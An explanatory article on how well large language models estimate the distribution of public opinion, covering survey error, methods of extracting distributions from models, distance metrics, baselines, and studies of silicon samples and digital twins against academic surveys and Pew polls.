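# How accurately language models estimate the distribution of public opinion

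## What is being estimated and how error is measured

A public opinion survey asks a sample of people the same question and uses their answers to estimate how a whole population would reply. The result is a response distribution, which is the share of the population that would choose each answer (for example, 20% "strongly support" and 35% "somewhat support"). News reports usually give only the topline, the figure for the population as a whole, while researchers also break the answers down by party, age, religion or education. Surveys are slow and expensive, so since the early 2020s researchers and companies have tried to get the same distributions from large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some instruct a model to answer as thousands of imagined respondents, while others ask it what percentage of people hold each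 view.

Researchers can test a model's estimates by comparing its percentages with those of a real survey. This is harder than it looks, partly because polls have their own errors and partly because the same model can produce quite different distributions depending on how a researcher extracts them.

### How a survey arrives at its percentages

Many tests of language models take their real answers from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults run by the Pew Research Center. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* describes a June 2026 survey in which Pew invited 4,069 panel members and 3,488 answered. To recruit members, Pew draws households at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It then writes to each household and picks the adult with the next birthday.

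Random selection lets a statistician calculate how far off the result is likely to be by chance. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 3.1 points of the true share. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups have wider margins because they are smaller. Pew's margin was 1.8 points for the full sample, 2.6 for Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 2.8 for Republicans and people who lean Republican, so a measured gap between the parties is uncertain by nearly 4 points.

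People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. College graduates are more likely to take part. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose graduates make up half the sample but only 35% of adults. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy, weighting lowers estimated support from 50% to 47%. Pew weights its panel on many characteristics, including age, education, race, religion, party, and whether and how people voted in 2024. Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a sample with uneven weights has the sampling error of a smaller sample.

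### Why a poll is an imperfect yardstick

Weighting corrects only for differences that the pollster has measured. In the June 2026 survey, 12% of the people Pew approached had responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited had agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the active members it sampled replied. The product of these rates is a cumulative response rate of 3%. If that 3% differ from everyone else in some way that age, party and the other weighting variables do not capture, the estimate will be off and the margin of error will not reflect the error.

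Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) lists nonresponse of this kind with two other sources of error that the margin omits: people missing from the sampling list, and people who misunderstand a question or misreport their views. Together these make the average total error close to twice what the margin implies. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* analyzed 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 and found that about 23% missed the certified result by more than their theoretical margin, where chance alone would produce 5%. In the November 2026 midterms, final polling averages had the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage, according to Keeter's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), which compared them with unofficial counts in 27 Senate and governor races and an estimate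 of the national House vote. This happened even though Democratic supporters were more likely to take the surveys, which by itself would make polls overstate that advantage.

Surveys are the only evidence of how common most attitudes are, such as how many Americans think the economic system is unfair. There is no equivalent of an election count to check them against, and the answers depend partly on how the question is worded. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated answers with real ones and acknowledges that treating the human answers as the truth ignores the biases in them.

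How much this matters depends on the kind of survey. Many cheap online polls are opt-in, meaning that people sign themselves up, often for small rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 such respondents. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% fell for at least one of the traps. Before any screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, regardless of topic. A model that disagrees with such a sample may be more accurate than the sample. People can also now set AI programs to fill in opt-in surveys for the rewards, so models risk being tested against AI-generated answers. In a hypothetical calculation by Pew Research Center, five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month this way. Cheating on Pew's own panel, where members hold one account each and take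 fewer than two surveys a month, would earn $22 a month. Randomly recruited panels are largely immune to bogus respondents, which makes them a much better benchmark.

A model whose estimate differs from a good poll by two or three points has done about as well as a second poll would. If the estimate differs from a large random sample by ten or twelve points, most of that gap is probably the model's error.

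### Getting a distribution out of a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, so when it is given the opening of an interview, it continues the interview. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further, with sample conversations and ratings of its replies, to act as a helpful assistant. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained, and the companies with the most capable models do not release the base versions. This matters for opinion research because an assistant learns to give a good answer, while estimating public opinion requires the full range of answers that people give, including rare and badly worded ones.

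Emulation is the method closest to an ordinary survey. The model repeatedly answers as one person at a time, and the researcher adds up the answers. Each run usually starts from a persona, a description of the person the model should answer as. The result is a simulated respondent, and a collection of them is called a silicon sample. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave base models an interview excerpt in which the participant had said he was a Democrat, followed by the survey question, and had them write the reply. Post-trained models were instructed to answer as a participant with that attribute. Each model gave 100 free-text replies per question without being shown the answer options, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The sorting adds some error too. On a test batch, the second model agreed with a human annotator 74%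 of the time.

Enlarging a silicon sample reduces error less than enlarging a human one, because more runs average out the randomness in a model's replies but do not correct its bias. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 would shrink a margin of error calculated from the number of respondents by two thirds. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study by a survey company with an obvious interest in the answer, that increase reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

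In direct estimation, the model estimates the whole distribution of answers instead of simulating individual respondents. The researcher shows the model the question and its answer options, names the population, and asks what percentage would choose each option, with the percentages adding to 100. This task is closer to recalling a fact about a group than to role-playing one of its members.

Researchers can also estimate a distribution without having the model write anything. They letter the answers A to D and look up the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. If A has a probability of 0.2, they take that to mean 20% of the population would choose A. This method is fast and was standard for years, but models often favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of what the answer says. Ahnert and colleagues tested this with 32 million simulated answers from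 ten models to questions from American and German surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or swapped full text for letters, and measured how often a simulated person still gave the same answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the larger models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model wrote out its choice. They advise against using token probabilities at all.

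In a simpler test, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto told models how biased a coin was and asked for a flip (*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2024). The probabilities the models assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The same models came much closer when they wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the percentages. A poor score from letter probabilities can therefore reflect how the researcher measured the model's estimate rather than what the model has learned about public opinion.

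Some studies also combine these methods. Ahnert and colleagues asked for stated percentages for each persona and then averaged them. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 20 sets of human answers, uses letter probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models tend to do better at emulation and post-trained models at direct estimation, so the choice of method partly explains why published results disagree.

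### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose a survey asks about a policy and offers four answers, and a model produces its own distribution for the same question.

| Answer | Real share (%) | Model's share (%) | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 20 | 5 | −15 | −15 |
| Somewhat support | 35 | 60 | +25 | +10 |
| Somewhat oppose | 30 | 30 | 0 | +10 |
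| Strongly oppose | 15 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (15 + 25 + 0 + 10)/2 = 25 points, or 0.25. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced person twice, once under the answer they are missing from and once under the answer they were wrongly added to. A distance of 0.25 means the model has put a quarter of the population under the wrong answer. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

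Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. It measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If each step counts as one unit, the distance is the sum of the absolute running totals of the differences between the distributions, which here is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.35. Moving people directly gives the same result. 15% of the population must move one step, from "somewhat support" to "strongly support", and 10% must move two steps, from "somewhat support" to "strongly oppose", for a total of 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.35.

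A different model might answer 45, 35, 20 and 0%. Its total variation distance is also 0.25, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.65, nearly double the earlier model's, because it shifts people from the opposing end to the supporting end. Wasserstein distance makes no sense for answers without a natural order, such as a choice between parties, so Ahnert and colleagues used total variation for votes and Wasserstein for attitude scales.

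Mean absolute error is the average miss per answer, here (15 + 25 + 0 + 10)/4 = 12.5 percentage points. It is the easiest of the measures to understand but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how many answers the question offers. An average miss of 5 points can therefore be very good or very bad, depending on the questions. For example, a total variation distance of 0.25 is a mean absolute error of 25 points on a yes-or-no question, 12.5 points with four answers and only 5 points with ten.

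Some papers rescale these measures or convert them to measures of similarity. One common version divides the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale (three steps in the example) and subtracts the result from 1. High scores on this version can be misleading. The model in the table gets 1 − 0.35/3, or 0.88, while a forecaster who knew nothing and gave every answer 25% would get 0.93.

Hu and colleagues designed their score to prevent that misunderstanding. They divide the model's total variation distance by the distance for equal shares, subtract the result from 1, and multiply by 100. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than equal shares. For the question in the table, the model's distance is 0.25 and the distance for equal shares is 0.15, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.25/0.15), or about −67. In practice they divide by the average equal-shares distance over each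 set of questions, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when real opinion is evenly split. Ten of the 45 models they tested in 2025 scored below zero overall.

No method should be expected to reach a distance of zero, because the survey itself is a sample. On this question, the true shares would differ on average by about 0.02 from the result of a random survey of 1,000 people, and by about 0.07 from the result for a subgroup of 100. To find the best reasonably achievable score, Ahnert and colleagues repeatedly drew a third of the real respondents and measured how well they matched the rest of the data.

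### Centre, spread and the distance between groups

A distance measures the size of an error but not its kind, which matters to anyone who wants to know what people think. If the answers in the table are numbered from 1 to 4, the real average is 2.40 and the model's is 2.35, so the model gets the centre almost exactly right. But its spread is too small. In reality 35% of people hold a strong view one way or the other, compared with 10% in the model's version, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, falls from 0.94 to 0.43. The alternative model, with 45, 35, 20 and 0%, has an average of 1.75, so it gets the centre wrong and would mislead a reader about which side was winning and by how much.

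An estimate with too little spread shows false consensus, meaning that the public appears to agree more than it does. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, however many people it simulates. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to make some answers appear nearly universal, and that they also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. These two errors can easily occur together when the model understates disagreement within each group.

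A model can estimate overall support for a policy correctly and still be wrong about the groups within the population. If 70% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size support a policy, overall support (the topline) is 50%. A model that estimates 95% for the first group and 5% for the second also gets a topline of 50%, so its topline error is zero. But it puts the gap between the groups at 90 points instead of 40, and the share of each group that disagrees with its own majority at 5% instead of 30%.

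The variance shows how much of the disagreement is within groups and how much is between them. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance is p(1 − p), which at a topline of 50% is 0.25 for both the public and the model. This total is the sum of the variance within groups, which is the average of each group's p(1 − p), and the variance between groups, which is the average squared distance of each group from the topline.

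| | Within groups | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real public (70% and 30%) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Model (95% and 5%) | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

Differences between the groups account for 16% of the disagreement in the real public but 81% in the model's version, and the rest is among people of the same group. Neither the topline nor the total variance would show this error. A randomly chosen supporter of the policy has a 70% chance of coming from the first group in reality, but a 95% chance according to the model.

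Catching this error requires comparing groups directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues measure the total variation distance between each pair of groups, then divide the distance in the model's answers by the distance in the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model keeps the groups as far apart as they really are. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so the model exaggerates the difference. A ratio below 1 means that it makes the groups too similar. A model can make either error and still have a respectable topline. The system that Verasight tested pulled every group towards an even split, and it missed the topline by 6.6 points on average but missed Democrats by 13.8 and Republicans by 11.7.

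### What a model has to beat

A distance of 0.25 means little unless one knows what a simpler method would have scored. The usual minimum baseline gives every answer an equal share, which takes no knowledge of opinion. Real opinion on many questions is fairly evenly divided, and on those questions this baseline is never far off. Across the questions and groups that Meister and colleagues used, equal shares were on average 0.36 from the truth. On the 59 economic questions of Grief-Albert and colleagues, the figures were 0.271 for total variation and 0.582 for Wasserstein distance. The baseline's error also varied between groups in the economic survey, from 0.343 for very liberal respondents to 0.235 for very conservative ones, because the liberals agreed with one another more. Comparing a model's raw error across studies therefore requires the matching baselines.

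The opposite strategy is to assign every respondent to the most popular answer. In the worked example, this gives a total variation distance of 0.65, compared with 0.15 for equal shares, even though the forecaster correctly identified the most popular answer. Meister and colleagues also included this baseline, and its distance averaged 0.71.

A stricter test for group estimates compares them with a baseline that ignores group differences. Ahnert and colleagues created one by randomly shuffling the real answers among respondents, which preserves the topline but removes the differences between groups. For the policy with 70% and 30% support, shuffling puts both groups at about 50%, an error of 20 points each. The model's estimates of 95% and 5% are each off by 25 points, so they are less accurate than assuming the groups don't differ.

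People's own guesses are a more practical baseline. Anyone who consults a model about public opinion would otherwise have guessed, so the model is useful if it is more accurate than the guess, even if it is much less accurate than a poll. To measure this baseline, Meister and colleagues had four crowd workers estimate each of the same distributions from the same questions.

A model's estimate can also be compared with an older poll. Pew Research Center points out that opinion on most issues is remarkably stable, and a survey from a year or two ago will often be very close to current opinion. If an earlier poll on the example question had found 23, 34, 29 and 14%, it would be 0.03 from the current truth, which models are unlikely to match soon. But published polls are part of the text that models learn from, so a model with a good score may only be repeating one. Ahnert and colleagues added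 the 2025 German federal election to their data because answers to the older surveys might have leaked into the models' training. Results that did not exist when the model made its prediction provide an out-of-sample test. An older poll doesn't help when events have just moved opinion or when nobody has asked the question before, and a reliable estimate from a model would be most useful in those cases.

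## Simulated respondents compared with academic surveys

Large academic surveys are a demanding test of simulated respondents because they publish each person's answers, not just the totals. Researchers can therefore check a model against the whole population, groups within it and individuals. Models have come fairly close to population averages but have done worse on groups, on the links between people's traits and their opinions, and on individuals.

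### From a survey file to a silicon sample

Many of these comparisons use the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that interviews Americans around each presidential election. Its data file has one row per respondent and one column per question. To simulate a respondent, a researcher writes some of a row's entries out as a persona, for example a 46-year-old married white woman with a college degree who calls herself a moderate and leans Republican. The researcher leaves out her answer to the question under study, asks the model that question and records the reply. Repeating this for every row gives two columns of answers, one from people and one from the model, and the researcher can calculate the same averages, spreads and correlations from both.

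Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named this method silicon sampling and explained why the personas should come from real survey rows. Any estimate of how a population votes is a weighted average:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | background) × P

Here P(vote | background) is how people of a given background vote, and P(background) is how common that background is. A model can be right about how each group votes but wrong about how common each group is, because people who write online don't represent the public. Suppose it has correctly learned that 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans vote Republican, but Democrats wrote 60% of the political text in its training data and Republicans wrote 40%. Without personas, its estimate of the Republican vote would tend towards 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 42%. If the survey has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so will the personas,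 and the estimate rises to 50%. Personas don't correct errors in what the model has learned about how each group votes.

### Matching votes, and the opinions models give by default

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They gave it up to ten traits for each respondent in the American National Election Studies (ANES), including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and had it complete a sentence about whom the person had voted for. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020. The real respondents reported 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%, so GPT-3 was off by 1.3, 4.5 and 6.0 points.

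The model chose the same presidential candidate as the individual respondent in 85% to 89% of cases, probably in large part because it knew the respondent's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, 74% to 82% for weak ones, and 53% to 62% for independents who lean towards neither party, which is not much better than chance. Because American presidential votes follow party so closely, the test gives little evidence of how well the model predicts opinions on subjects where party is a poor guide.

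A model can also estimate the overall result accurately without simulating any real person. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), researchers drew each simulated respondent's traits at random, in the proportions found among ANES respondents. The simulated 2020 vote split was closer to the real one than the split from a simulated sample that copied each real respondent's traits. Over ten runs, Joe Biden's share averaged 57.4% and hardly varied.

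*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined which opinions models give when they have no persona. The researchers built OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, and used it to compare the answers of nine models with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Post-training widened the gap and moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. It could also remove nearly all disagreement from a model's answers. For example, the post-trained model text-davinci-003 put approval of Biden above 99%. No model represented people over 65, Mormons or widowed people well. Telling the models to answer as members of a group improved the match only modestly.

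The finding about post-training is less certain than it appears. Santurkar and colleagues used letter probabilities, which are an unreliable measure, and scored them with a version of Wasserstein similarity that favors evenly spread answers. On this metric, ada, a small base model, beat text-davinci-003 for every ideological group, with scores of 0.79 to 0.82 against 0.66 to 0.72. A model that gave each letter a similar probability regardless of the question might do as well as ada. The near-unanimous approval of Biden is stronger evidence because it would not resemble American opinion on any metric.

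### Averages, spread and regression coefficients

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later research generally cites Bisbee and colleagues (2024) as an example of models reproducing a survey's overall results. Most of Bisbee and colleagues' findings were less favourable. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answer 30 times as each of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. Each simulated respondent rated 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

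Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, and the ranking of the groups from most to least liked was largely right. But a standard deviation on these thermometers is around 20 points, so an average within that range could still be badly off. The simulated answers also varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups. On average, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and such errors were between 10 and 20 points. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme.

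The team then used the simulated data for regression, the analysis political scientists most often run on such data. A regression coefficient estimates how much an opinion changes with one trait while the other traits stay the same, for instance how much warmer women feel towards immigrants than men of the same age, race, education and party. The simulated coefficients differed from the real ones by more than chance would explain in 48% of cases, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. About 15% of all the coefficients (0.48 × 0.32) would therefore have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party were too large, and those for most other traits were much less accurate. Personas with only political traits gave results about as accurate as the full personas did, while those with only demographic traits gave far less accurate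 results on politically charged groups.

The same prompt also gave different results over time. OpenAI updated the model between a run in June 2023 and another in July, and afterwards the coldest and warmest ratings were less extreme. Nobody could have reproduced the original data with the new version. Researchers can now avoid most of this drift by using the dated versions that some companies offer of their models, or by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, whose files are free to download. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) used dated versions of OpenAI's models.

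### Policy opinions and party groups in newer models

Newer models have not clearly fixed the errors about groups. Shor and colleagues took 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey with over 17,000 respondents that year, and had each model answer as those respondents. Their paper is an unfinished draft that mentions 18 models in its abstract but includes about 30 in its tables. The figures below are median errors across the 30 questions, in percentage points.

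| Model | Whole population | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models in the test, had one of the smallest errors for the whole population but one of the largest for Republicans, which can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-3.5 on Republicans but worse on independents. It picked the majority side on more questions (90% against 80%), but its mean error for the whole population was larger (14.0 points against 10.2), and it missed one question by 61 points. All of these models are small or inexpensive, so the companies' largest models might do better.

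The models predicted individuals' answers moderately well. Claude 3 Haiku did best, matching the respondent's own answer 72% of the time and making about a third fewer errors than always predicting the majority opinion would. The models relied heavily on the respondent's party and used other traits much less accurately.

Companies that sell synthetic respondents often present them as a way to reach rare groups. Shor and colleagues conclude that models fail at this, but their figures, which come only from GPT-3.5, are more mixed. The mean error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans, slightly less than the 29.0 for white Republicans. However, the model picked the majority side on only half the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The survey included just 121 Black Republicans, giving a margin of error of about 9 points, so it may itself have the majority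 wrong on close questions. The larger problem is that GPT-3.5 was badly wrong about Republicans in general.

Small changes to the prompt also changed the results. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in the same words, but shuffled their order 100 times. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On the steadiest question, about border patrols, the range was 6 points. Some of this variation is probably ordinary randomness in the model's replies, which a researcher could measure by running a single order 100 times. Anyone who ran the simulation only once could have been several points off without knowing it.

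### Simulating particular people

A persona with ten traits fits many different people, so it cannot capture what distinguishes them. Digital twins are meant to solve this by giving the model far more information about each person. Polling companies have tested them too, but the largest academic test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Its American participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, which took 145 minutes on average. The researchers made each twin by putting a person's full set of answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. They then ran 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, with 1,784 of these people and their twins. They had registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not choose outcomes that made the twins look good or bad.

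To measure accuracy, they divided the average error by the length of the answer scale and subtracted the result from 1. They also calculated the correlation between people and their twins on each outcome, which shows whether people who scored higher than others had twins that also scored higher.

| What the model received about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
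| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly higher than the 73% the model scores without any information about the person, and random answers score 63%. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic traits barely improved accuracy, but it did help the model rank people. For example, if two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a scale and both twins answer 3, the average error is one point and the twins show no difference between the people. If the twins answer 3 and 5, the average error is still one point, but the order is right.

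The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as imprecise as asking ten people. The human and twin averages differed statistically significantly on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also varied less than the humans on 154 outcomes.

The researchers sort the errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, or a lack of variety, because the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The second is stereotyping. The main evidence is that the twins' answers were even closer to those of personas given only 14 demographic traits. This evidence is weaker, because both versions used the same model and shared those traits, so they would resemble each other even if the model used no stereotypes. The third is representation bias, as the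 researchers report that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias, which distorts opinion research most directly because it shifts the overall results. The twins were more inclined than real people to think that others are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. The last is hyper-rationality, since the twins knew facts that the people they represented did not and avoided some common errors of reasoning.

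Human answers are also hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the participants' records and on up to 650 people's real answers to the question being predicted. Its predictions for the remaining people had a correlation below 0.29. Compared with that, the twins' correlation of 0.20 looks less poor, especially since they were given no answers to the new questions. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the twins' predictions, nor did fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier data.

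*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much better twins of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. With up to 766 earlier answers per person, open-weight models that run on a single graphics processor reached a best accuracy of 79% and a best correlation of 0.59. The questions probably explain more of the difference than the models do. Only about 7 of the 183 test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most of the others covered topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one fact about a person often follows from another, as housing does from income and family. Accuracy on those questions doesn't show that a model can predict someone's views.

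*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on political attitudes, using a 2024 telephone survey in Taiwan. The models received a respondent's answers to 28 questions and five demographic traits, then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions without examples of other individuals' answers to those 14. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents. The model's improvement over choosing the most common answer was therefore nearly half that of the random forest. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 67% on which party would do most for welfare and 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. The random forest scored 56% on the independence question. Because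 the prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question, the test measures how well models distinguish between individuals, not how well they estimate public opinion as a whole.

These results complicate the finding that models make opinion too uniform. The two best models kept 84% to 85% of the real standard deviation, while the random forest kept 72%. Any method designed to predict individuals correctly tends to lose variety, because scoring on individual accuracy favors models that exaggerate agreement. Suppose 70% of the people who fit a persona support a policy. A model that always answers "support" is right about 70% of them but shows no disagreement. A model that answers "support" 70% of the time reproduces the real split but matches individuals only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

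### Groups that are too uniform and answers that fit together too well

A model can estimate every group's average correctly and still misrepresent the opinions within those groups. If half of a group rates the police at 20 on a feeling thermometer and half at 80, a model that answers 50 for every member gets the average right but misses the disagreement. Wang and colleagues (2025) call this flattening. According to Shor and colleagues' summary of that work, models misrepresent the diversity of perspectives within identity groups and can reduce a group to a few stereotypical traits. A reader of such results might conclude that a minority within a group, such as Republicans who favour gun control or religious Democrats, hardly exists.

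Flattening also misleads researchers who use simulated data to plan real surveys. Bisbee and colleagues considered a study of whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. The sample size such a study needs is proportional to (spread/change)². In the real data, the spread was 31.4 points and the change was 7.8, which gives (31.4/7.8)² = 16.2. In the simulated data, they were 16.1 and 12.5, which gives 1.7. A researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit 33 partisans to have a 99% chance of detecting the change, but would actually need about 300.

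Another error is in how answers to different questions correlate. Suppose half the public supports a carbon tax and half supports a ban on assault rifles.

| | Support both | Carbon tax only | Rifle ban only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Model | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.8 |

The model correctly estimates overall support for each policy, but it wrongly sorts most people into those who support both and those who oppose both. In reality, 40% of people support one policy and oppose the other, while in the model's estimate only 10% do. This error would badly mislead anyone trying to judge whether a coalition could form around some combination of policies.

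There is some evidence that models overstate the polarization between the parties. Shor and colleagues used all 30 policy answers to place real and simulated respondents on a single left-right scale. The models put people in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.76 between real and simulated positions, but 26 of the 27 models in that analysis overstated the polarization. This fits with how heavily the models rely on party, since a simulated Democrat who gives the typical Democratic answer to every question will have more consistent views than most real Democrats.

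Argyle and colleagues tested these correlations directly by giving GPT-3 each person's answers to 11 ANES questions and having it predict the answer to a twelfth. They repeated this for different questions, then measured the association between each pair of questions with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that determine each other. The associations in the simulated data were close to the real ones, with an average difference of −0.026. However, one answer in every pair was real, which made the task easier than generating a full set of consistent answers for an invented person.

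Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 of the respondents and newer models, including GPT-5 mini. He tried 66 combinations of model, prompt format, persona traits and temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Of these, 53 produced usable answers to every question. The correlation between the real and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. The average error in Cramér's V was at least 0.08 in every case, up from 0.05 for GPT-3. This may be partly because GPT-3 was a base model and all the newer ones were post-trained. The best result came from GPT-3.5, the oldest model he tried, so the problem remains with newer models.

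### What a match with a published survey leaves open

A silicon sample takes much of its data from the survey it is supposed to replace. The survey supplies the mix of ages, religions and parties, and the model only fills in the remaining answers. Party and ideology, the most useful traits in a persona, are themselves attitudes that researchers can measure only by asking people. Anyone simulating opinion this year would therefore need a recent survey to know how many people now call themselves Republicans or independents.

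A researcher can also set up a simulation in many reasonable ways, and a good match may come from trying several and reporting the best. Cummins chose the best of his set-ups using half of the human respondents, then tested it on the other half. With the ANES data, the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. In a smaller study of how belief in a just world relates to racial preference, the best set-up estimated the correlation between the two scales almost perfectly in one half but missed it by 0.38 in the other. That study had only 85 participants, so some of the change came from differences between the two halves.

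The most serious uncertainty is whether the survey results were already in the model's training data, since the ANES and the Cooperative Election Study are both public. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey because they were reasonably certain that all their models' training data extended that far. This makes the survey a fair test of what the models learned about opinion in 2021, but it also makes memorized answers hard to rule out.

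The digital-twin studies clearly suggest that familiarity with an experiment helps. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed.

The 2020 election is a partial check, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The model matched the votes of 89% of individual voters that year, slightly more than in 2012 or 2016, probably because most people's party still predicted their vote. But it overstated Donald Trump's share among the respondents by 6 points, its largest error in the three elections.

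## Tests against new polls and election results

Models may have learned the results of older academic surveys in training, so a match with those surveys is hard to interpret. Polls about recent events reduce this problem, and elections that haven't happened yet eliminate it. In these tests, models have estimated a few heavily polled political opinions about as well as a second poll would, but they have been much less accurate on most other subjects. A forecast of the 2026 Senate elections was somewhat less accurate than the polls.

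Most of this evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit, and Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. Both have reasons to hope that simulated respondents fail. Verasight's reports are still useful because they include prompts, question wording and many individual results, so outsiders can check the reasoning. Some of those results favour the models.

### Pew's test of digital twins

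In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the Pew researchers Chapekis, Lau and colleagues examined whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. They concluded that these synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also found the near-unanimous answers and exaggerated differences between groups mentioned earlier.

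Models other than Pew's twins have also had difficulty with Republicans. In the comparison with the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, three of the four models in the table were least accurate about them. According to a Pew Research Center Q&A on AI and polling, the wider research has found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Pew accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but it would still object because it holds that polling means asking real people. Deane's *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026) states that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

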